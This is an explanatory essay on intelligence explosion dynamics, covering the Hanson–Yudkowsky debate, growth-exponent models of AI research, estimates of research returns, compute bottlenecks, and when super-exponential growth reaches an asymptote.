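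Yudkowsky contrasts this with a loop like Solomonoff's, in which the engineers are software running on the chips they design. If their chips doubled in speed six times, they would work 64 times as fast. Both loops are recursive in the everyday sense, but only the second would change the shape of the growth curve much. AI research in 2026 is between the two, since AI systems do some of the thinking and people do the rest.

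Hanson replied that finding a feedback loop isn't enough to show that growth will accelerate, because many factors in an economy reinforce one another without having that effect. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop needn't lead to runaway growth. If each round of research makes the next one less productive, progress with feedback can even be slower than the original trend.

A strong loop can also run into a slow step. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. If human code review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project can finish at most ten times as fast. At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A company's gains shrink until it speeds up the slow step, and then they can grow again until another step limits them. Recursive progress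 might therefore come in bursts, which could average out to a fairly smooth curve.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Recursive self-improvement can be quick or slow, so other writers, like Vinge, have classified takeoffs by speed. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. As with Vinge's soft takeoff, though, people could disagree about when a takeoff began and ended.

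Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

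*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains how steady progress in AI could fail this test, which counts a takeoff as slow if total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Suppose AI can do any job a person can, and its output triples every year while human output stays at 1. Four years before AI output matches human output, it is only 1/81. Over those four years, total output rises from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. The next year, AI output rises from 1 to 3, and total output doubles from 2 to 4. The takeoff counts as fast, although AI output grew at the same rate throughout. If AI output had grown 2.5-fold a year instead, the takeoff would have counted as slow. The test is therefore a poor way to judge whether AI itself progressed smoothly.

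Economic change may also lag far behind progress in AI. Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A company could develop AI far beyond human ability while factories, hospitals and governments changed much more slowly. That would be a fast takeoff in AI capability, but it might not yet be one in world output.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

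In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence could make growth extraordinarily fast. Hanson guessed that, after a transition of several years, the economy might eventually take between a week and a month to double. They disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local rise in capability, which both men called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes him explaining that "fast" means weeks or hours, and that the resulting AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around". Hanson expected many systems from many firms to improve together.

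Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had a better idea or a longer head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had never made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

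Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer a little, but engineering depends mostly on the engineer's brain, which stays the same. An AI that improved its own thinking would improve the most important part. Yudkowsky's best evidence that such improvements might be achievable comes from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size expected for a primate of our build, and natural selection produced them by trial and error, without the steps taking longer and longer. If better brain designs became much harder to find on the way to human intelligence, evolution should have slowed down. The inference is shaky because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, selection for intelligence may have become stronger over the same period.

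Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.0006, they multiply to about 400,000. He thought an AI would improve at a pace people found comfortable only if returns diminished at just the right rate. The explosion would begin inside the AI, because nobody can rewrite a human brain the way an AI could rewrite itself.

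This explanation of how AI might outpace people does not show why one AI would also outpace the others. Hanson's best argument addressed this gap by distinguishing an AI system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or exchange. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and firms share standards and buy from one another, the whole industry can grow very fast without any one project pulling far ahead. To do so, a project would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights that its rivals lacked. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a millionfold, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. He saw no evidence of such a series in AI research. Yudkowsky answered that people would still be in danger if a group of AI systems outpaced them together.

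So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about competition. The best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic were within two points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. All the leading models use the Transformer, so the most valuable architectural idea of the period hasn't given any one company a lasting lead. Anthropic says ideas of this size arrive years apart. In between, most progress consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, much like the accumulation of small insights Hanson described.

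Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than Hanson about what kind of system would work. Hanson was sympathetic to Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, whereas Yudkowsky insisted that intelligence lies in the ability to learn. Today's models do learn, and one general design can handle both conversation and programming. But they need enormous amounts of text, which partly supports Hanson's emphasis on content. They also can't easily rewrite themselves as Yudkowsky imagined, because changing a model substantially takes another expensive training run. For now, that makes an intelligence explosion within hours hard to picture.

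Yudkowsky's central prediction hasn't been tested since 2008, because he expected people to improve AI at an ordinary pace until it could improve itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement could then widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. If AI research ran eight times as fast as today, a three-month lead would equal two years of progress at today's pace.

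Rivals may also find it harder to catch up by copying. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread their gains widely mainly because information leaked between competitors. But according to Salvaggio, when METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it could help others develop similar techniques. If laboratories keep such techniques secret, Hanson's reasoning implies that the gaps between them will grow.

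## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it stall?

Whether a feedback loop runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Most recent models of AI research express this in a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability measure, dA/dt is the yearly rate at which A is growing at a given moment, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, r, is the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

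### How much depends on the exponent

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). When r is 1, A drops out, so the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, every gain in A lowers the percentage rate, so A keeps rising but falls behind any exponential. When r is above 1, every gain raises the rate, and growth is super-exponential.

To get A at a particular date, rearrange the equation as dA/A^r = k dt and add up both sides from the start, when A = 1. For r = 1 the answer is A = e^(kt). For any other r it is

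A^(1−r) = 1 + (1 − r)kt

If r is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks over time and reaches zero when t = 1/((r − 1)k). A becomes infinite at that point, a vertical asymptote like the one in Solomonoff's example. The table uses k = 0.7 per year, which makes A roughly double in the first year whichever exponent applies.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
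| 1 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 20 | 33 | 74 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 169,000 |
| 14.3 | 1,000 | 22,000 | infinite |

After one year the outer columns differ by about 5%, far less than the error in current measures of AI progress. After ten years they differ by a factor of 840. A forecaster who knew that r was between 0.9 and 1.1 would therefore know almost nothing about the tenth year. Even with an exponent above 1, the explosion can be far off. With r = 1.01 and the same k, the asymptote is 143 years away.

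The exponent can also change. Research cited in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* found that the growth rate of the human population over the past million years was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 1960 model that extended this kind of growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The old curve had fitted the data for a very long time, but it did not show when the pattern would end.

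### Where the exponent comes from

A modeller could simply guess r. Most prefer to build it from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which describes how researchers produce technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, a hundredfold improvement in the technology cuts its percentage growth rate by a factor of ten.

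With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones explains past exponential progress by exponential growth in the number of researchers. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research inside the economy produces the technology, but long-run growth still requires a growing number of researchers.

AI can supply that population. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

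dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant corresponding to k, and r = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers gained from each improvement outweigh the extra difficulty of the next. With λ = 0.6, for example, r is 1.1 if β = 0.5 and 0.9 if β = 0.7.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the same contest with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies, which together write two papers a month. The pace of progress then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

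| | Fizzle | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| r = 1 + λ − β | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| λ/β | 0.63 | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so even twice as many researchers need longer to finish it. In the explosion, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, so the doublings get faster, and all of them together take eight months. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

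The last two rows are there because the notation can be confusing. Eth and Davidson use r for λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Here r is called the returns ratio. Both it and 1 + λ − β are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but the returns ratio contains less information about speed. A ratio of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which puts the asymptote at 14 years in the earlier example, or from λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, which puts it at 71 years.

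### Estimates from past research

The returns ratio compares the growth of a technology with the growth of the effort behind it, so researchers can estimate the ratio from human research, before AI does the work. Eth and Davidson ask whether the ratio is high enough for a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better software alone while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

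Epoch AI's best evidence comes from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the number of people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning, and estimated a returns ratio of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

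Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4. They go higher than the image-recognition figure because they think it leaves out the improvements developers make to models after the main training, and the ability of new models to do things that old ones couldn't do at any price. They suggest that correcting for either omission might double the ratio, but these are rough judgements with little data behind them.

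Even the narrower range for image recognition allows very different outcomes. If no effort is duplicated (λ = 1) and k is again 0.7, a returns ratio of 0.8 makes AI 57 times as efficient after ten years. With a ratio of 1.4, efficiency becomes infinite after five years, and with 2.4, after less than two and a half.

The data have other weaknesses. A count of authors does not measure changes in their ability. The efficiency figures mostly concern the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running each one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced their own estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The range extended from below 1 to above 1, with a central estimate of 1.89 for language models. They described the available measures of research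 inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure the cost of running models. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

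Most of that uncertainty comes from the efficiency figure, which pools four sources that disagree widely. Prices for running open models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test imply that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. At the other extreme, researchers retrained old language-model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, as the Transformer's did, and that gains which would have helped at any scale came to about 9% a year. Dividing that lower rate by the same growth in staff gives a ratio of around 0.1, which would rule out a software explosion. That is probably too pessimistic, since a laboratory with a fixed but very large number of chips could still discover improvements that work at its present scale. But laboratories made many of their past gains by scaling up, and nobody knows how many of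 those gains would have been available without the new chips.

### Harder ideas and physical limits

Thorstad thinks a singularity requires such extraordinary growth that its advocates need extraordinary evidence for it. They have to show not only that AI is improving quickly now, but that it will continue to improve, at an exponential rate or faster, until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

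One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while the growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help much, because the easier discoveries are made first and the remaining problems are harder, whoever works on them.

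This is a good argument against anyone who leaves out β, but the equation already includes it, and the outcome depends on whether β is bigger than λ. Thorstad's best-known example suggests that β can be much smaller than λ. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, so companies needed about eighteen times the effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Effort therefore doubled just over four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which is a returns ratio of roughly five. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, their numbers would have grown about three million-fold while the work became eighteen times harder.

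Eth and Davidson get a similar figure of about five for AI chips, and about seven for computing hardware in general. They warn that both may be too high, because some of the improvement came from larger factories and more experienced workers. Still, research productivity can fall steeply in a field with a high returns ratio.

Moore's law also illustrates Thorstad's point about physical limits, and the reply to this point is weaker. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, new factories cost billions of dollars, and many forecasters expect the doublings to end this decade if they haven't already. High returns in the past don't remove the limit set by the size of an atom. Software must also have a limit, because any given set of chips has some best possible program. Eth and Davidson accept that the returns ratio has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit.

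However, they doubt that the limit is close. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 already used close to 10^26. If software could learn as efficiently as a child does, there would be room for at least a hundredfold improvement. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which may be a lot. Limits of this kind would eventually end an explosion but wouldn't prevent one from starting. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

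Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale. The weather results are harder to dismiss. But this objection applies mainly to explosions in intelligence. In the model built from Jones's equation, growth comes from running more AI researchers, so each one can stay as intelligent as before.

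Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. As evidence that a little more intelligence produces much better designs, Chalmers noted that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. It may also be weak evidence about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries could have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

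In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a related distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving one's ability to do it. Progress in the first need not bring progress in the second. Walsh adds that returns may diminish, and that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponentially better machines would make slow progress on them. Walsh's distinction matters less now than it did in 2017, because laboratories use AI directly on AI research and no longer have to hope that skill at something else will carry over. His other two points depend on the same unknown returns as the rest of the dispute.

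### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

The discussion so far has assumed that research needs only labour. But AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds this to the model by making progress depend on both labour and research compute. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully, and the condition for an explosion is the same as before. If it is below 1, scarce compute limits research effort however much labour is added. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find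 as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves.

The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper over this period, while researchers became more expensive. The companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, as one would expect if the two were good substitutes, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

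Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. If an idea has to work in the largest models, a laboratory must test it at close to their size, and those models grew so fast that each test became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This approach gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

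So the same 27 observations support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an input. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was a third of the compute used for training, for every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This particularly weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

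A ceiling might also be very high. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which labour and compute matter equally today. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. Acceleration would eventually stop, but only after software was making ten years of progress at today's pace every four months. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity, though. At 0.71, the same formula gives a speed-up of less than sixfold.

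A commenter on Davidson's post objected that history contradicts the low-elasticity view. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million times, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If neither could replace the other, one of them should be almost worthless by now, yet laboratories still compete for both. Davidson found this convincing for raw compute, but the argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, because their number may have stayed about the same or even fallen.

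The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of them only about as good as OpenAI's median researcher. This company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if faster and better researchers helped all the way up to the human level and then stopped helping. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against the large-experiment version, but not decisive. A defender could say that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas human researchers constantly ask for more, which suggests that a shortage of chips is already close to limiting human researchers.

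Eth and Davidson offer some practical ways around the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute. They could also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, predicting how a known design will behave at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new design will work there at all. If useful tests must keep growing along with the best models, larger experiments may use up the compute that better algorithms save.

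### More copies or better minds?

The derivation of r treats A as efficiency, the amount of research a laboratory gets from each chip. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this models a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while each one may be no more intelligent than before. The essay regards this as a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive.

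For AI that still can't do everything, however, counting labour this way may overstate its contribution. Tadepalli observes that if only the total amount of labour matters, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and so is the idea that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a brilliant one.

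Tadepalli therefore separates capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency on the tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do will limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

The 1.07 above is Tadepalli's figure for efficiency. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, though its 95% interval, from 0.60 to 8.22, includes values too low for an explosion. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times,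 both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which might be the tightest constraint. If an AI had better research judgement than any person, the model would count that only as greater efficiency.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much extra thinking an AI system gets back when it invests its thinking in making bigger, faster or better-designed minds. This question covers both kinds of growth. He called the quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three possibilities.

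In an "intelligence fizzle", most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step, so a system's improvement is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. A system that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.91. If it reinvests that gain, the total rises to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI research is part of a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth gradually speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI system improves its own algorithms and hardware directly, and its growth becomes far faster than any in human history.

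Yudkowsky also extended the nuclear comparison from the debate with Hanson to the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod in six-inch steps, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off each time. Before the last step, Fermi said that this time the number would keep climbing, and it did. Someone who had only watched the graph would have expected it to level off again, but Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate where the threshold was.

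Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so AI researchers have to estimate the threshold from data like Tadepalli's. Two METR researchers built a set of models with seven other economists and described them in a note (METR, 2026). The least certain part was how much a more capable AI system would speed up the discovery of better algorithms. The researchers listed many reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and of chips for training or experiments, and AI skills that help only with research and development. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these reasons, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

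## Can an intelligence explosion have a completion date?

When the growth exponent is above 1, the equation gives a date, which modellers write as t*, at which AI capability becomes infinite. This is the point where the equation stops giving an answer. A bridge is complete when the remaining work reaches zero, but t* is not a completion date in this sense because the growth equation has no term for remaining work.

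### What the date means

Kendiukhov gives an example of how a model produces such a date. Human engineers improve AI by a steady percentage each year until it is as intelligent as they are. AI then takes over the engineering, and the exponent becomes 2. If people start out 100 times as intelligent as AI, and AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months, as processor performance used to, AI would catch up after ten years and become infinitely intelligent 2.2 years later.

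The date is precise only if the equation is already known, because a small error in the equation changes the date much more than a large error in the starting gap. If people were really 1,000 times as intelligent as AI, the infinity would come only five years later. But with an exponent of 1.1 after the handover, it would come more than 21 years after AI caught up, and with an exponent of exactly 1 it would never come.

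Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite. Solomonoff didn't believe it either, but his 1985 paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence* described a model in which it does. In the model, a community of computer scientists is made up partly of machines. Money buys more artificial researchers, the researchers make computing cheaper, and the same money then buys more of them. If each year's spending could buy enough machines at the starting price to match all the human computer scientists, the modelled community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. A tenth of that spending delays the infinity to 11.1 years, and a hundredth to 21.5.

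Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". The weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which would eventually require technologies nobody had yet discovered. In the 11-year case, Solomonoff therefore predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold, a size it reaches in the equations about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

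Those six weeks are the best argument for taking t* seriously. The curve reaches nearly all its large values just before the asymptote, so a forecaster gets almost the same date for hundredfold growth as for thousandfold growth. Kendiukhov quotes Johansen and Sornette, who say that singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Ord adds that a model that holds only briefly may still cover a huge range of capability. However, the constraints that the equation leaves out are most likely to matter in the steep final stretch.

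### Super-exponential growth without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all super-exponential growth leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. To see why, replace kA^r with f(A), which can be any rule that turns the current capability into a current rate of improvement. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date:

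t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the times taken by successive doublings in capability add up to a finite total, the growth curve has a vertical asymptote at a specific date. If the total is infinite, there is no such date, even if growth never stops accelerating.

The rule dA/dt = A log A is an example of the second kind. It produces the doubly exponential growth of Kurzweil's curves, in which each squaring of A takes the same time, so A is still finite at every date. Under the slightly stronger rule dA/dt = A(log A)², each squaring takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite in a finite time.

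The roboticist Hans Moravec found this boundary by trying a series of equations. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a loop in which knowledge makes computers faster and faster computers produce more knowledge. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because computers become both faster and more numerous, growth has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite time. Moravec had expected no asymptote between those two cases and was surprised that it appeared somewhere in that range.

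A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), locates the boundary more exactly. Any exponent above 1 produces an asymptote. Multiplying A by its logarithm, instead of raising it to a power, does not produce one, but multiplying A by the square of its logarithm does.

Ord suggests how AI research might follow the A log A rule. If there are A researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because having more colleagues gives them more to learn from, their combined contribution is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form too, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the range of rules between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and a little duplicated effort could push growth out of it. Ord would consider this range little more than a footnote if AI research were a continuous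 process.

### Feedback takes time

The equations so far assume that each tiny improvement starts speeding up research immediately. But a better training method doesn't help with the next round of research until someone has trained a model with it. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners barely notice steps that short, and a smooth curve describes them well, but a step in AI research can take months or years.

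The length of each step, which Ord calls the generation time, can change the result completely. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. On the smooth curve, A is infinite after exactly one year. If improvements take effect only at the end of each year, A has only doubled by then, and over the next four years it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If they take effect every month, A is 6.9 after a year and nearly 6 million after a year and a half.

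Shorter steps let the gains compound more often. But unless the steps keep getting shorter, only a finite number of them fit before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains never adds up to infinity, however large each gain is.

For an asymptote, the generation time must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many parts. If the steps take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, so only finitely many steps are finished by any date. The first thousand take about seven and a half years and the first million about fourteen. If the steps instead take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into one year.

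Capability must also grow without limit over those steps. This second condition is easier to meet, because the gains can shrink. Gains of 1, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on eventually take A past any level, but gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than 1. In Ord's model, A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if both conditions hold.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a process whose generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while each step multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. This process has no asymptote because its generation times shrink slightly too slowly. In another process, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. If the first step takes a year, A reaches infinity after about a century,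 although the first million steps add only 14 to it. Whether a process has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic its growth will be within anyone's lifetime.

Forecasters usually track the doubling time, which is easy to confuse with the generation time. In the example with yearly steps, A doubles once in the first year and nearly eleven times in the fifth, or about once every 34 days. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero even though each step still takes a full year. A doubling time that falls towards zero is therefore a sign of super-exponential growth, but not proof of an asymptote.

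### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

In the best-known version of Solomonoff's argument, which is simpler than his own equations, the generation time does shrink. Chalmers quotes this version from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Each doubling of computer speed is one generation and takes half as long as the last, so all the doublings fit into 48 months and both of Ord's conditions hold.

Now suppose that every doubling must take at least a month, perhaps because the machines need that long to make and install new chips. The table compares the two versions.

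| Capability | Doubling takes, no floor | Finished at month | Doubling takes, one-month floor | Finished at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 24 | 24 months | 24 |
| 4 | 12 months | 36 | 12 months | 36 |
| 8 | 6 months | 42 | 6 months | 42 |
| 16 | 3 months | 45 | 3 months | 45 |
| 32 | 1.5 months | 46.5 | 1.5 months | 46.5 |
| 64 | 23 days | 47.25 | 1 month | 47.5 |
| 1,024 | 1.4 days | 47.95 | 1 month | 51.5 |
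| About 1 million | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before 48 | 1 month | 61.5 |

With the floor, capability is 32-fold after 46.5 months and then doubles every month. That is more than 4,000-fold growth a year, but capability is finite at every date, so there is no asymptote. This floor delays a millionfold gain by only a little over a year, while a six-month floor would delay it until the end of year twelve. For planning, the length of the floor matters much more than the fact that a floor rules out infinite capability.

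The two-minute doubling in the table shows why some floor is likely. In those two minutes, the machines would have to design, manufacture and start using computers twice as fast as their own. According to Ord, replacing the current method of printing circuits on chips could take decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools. But repeatedly rewriting the scaffold will probably soon stop helping if the model itself never changes.

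AI might also shorten the slower loops. Ord discusses a suggestion by Eth and Davidson that each generation of AI could make the next one a little quicker to train. If this continued forever with large enough gains, the generation time would fall fast enough to produce an asymptote. Eth and Davidson don't expect it to continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach some limit.

The floor also depends on which technologies the explosion needs. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production. It describes the software loop as having the shortest delays, because it requires only training new models, and chip production as having the longest, because companies must build factories. If better software alone couldn't sustain an explosion, better software and chip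 technology together still might. But that explosion would depend partly on a slower loop, so its generation time would probably be longer.

### When only the measure becomes infinite

For some measures, A could really become infinite without anything impossible happening, unlike in the cases so far, where an infinite A was a sign that the model had failed. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it attempts an average of 10 tasks per failure. This figure rises to 20 after five months, 100 after nine months, and 1,000 about three days before the end of month ten. At the end of that month the system stops failing, and the figure becomes infinite.

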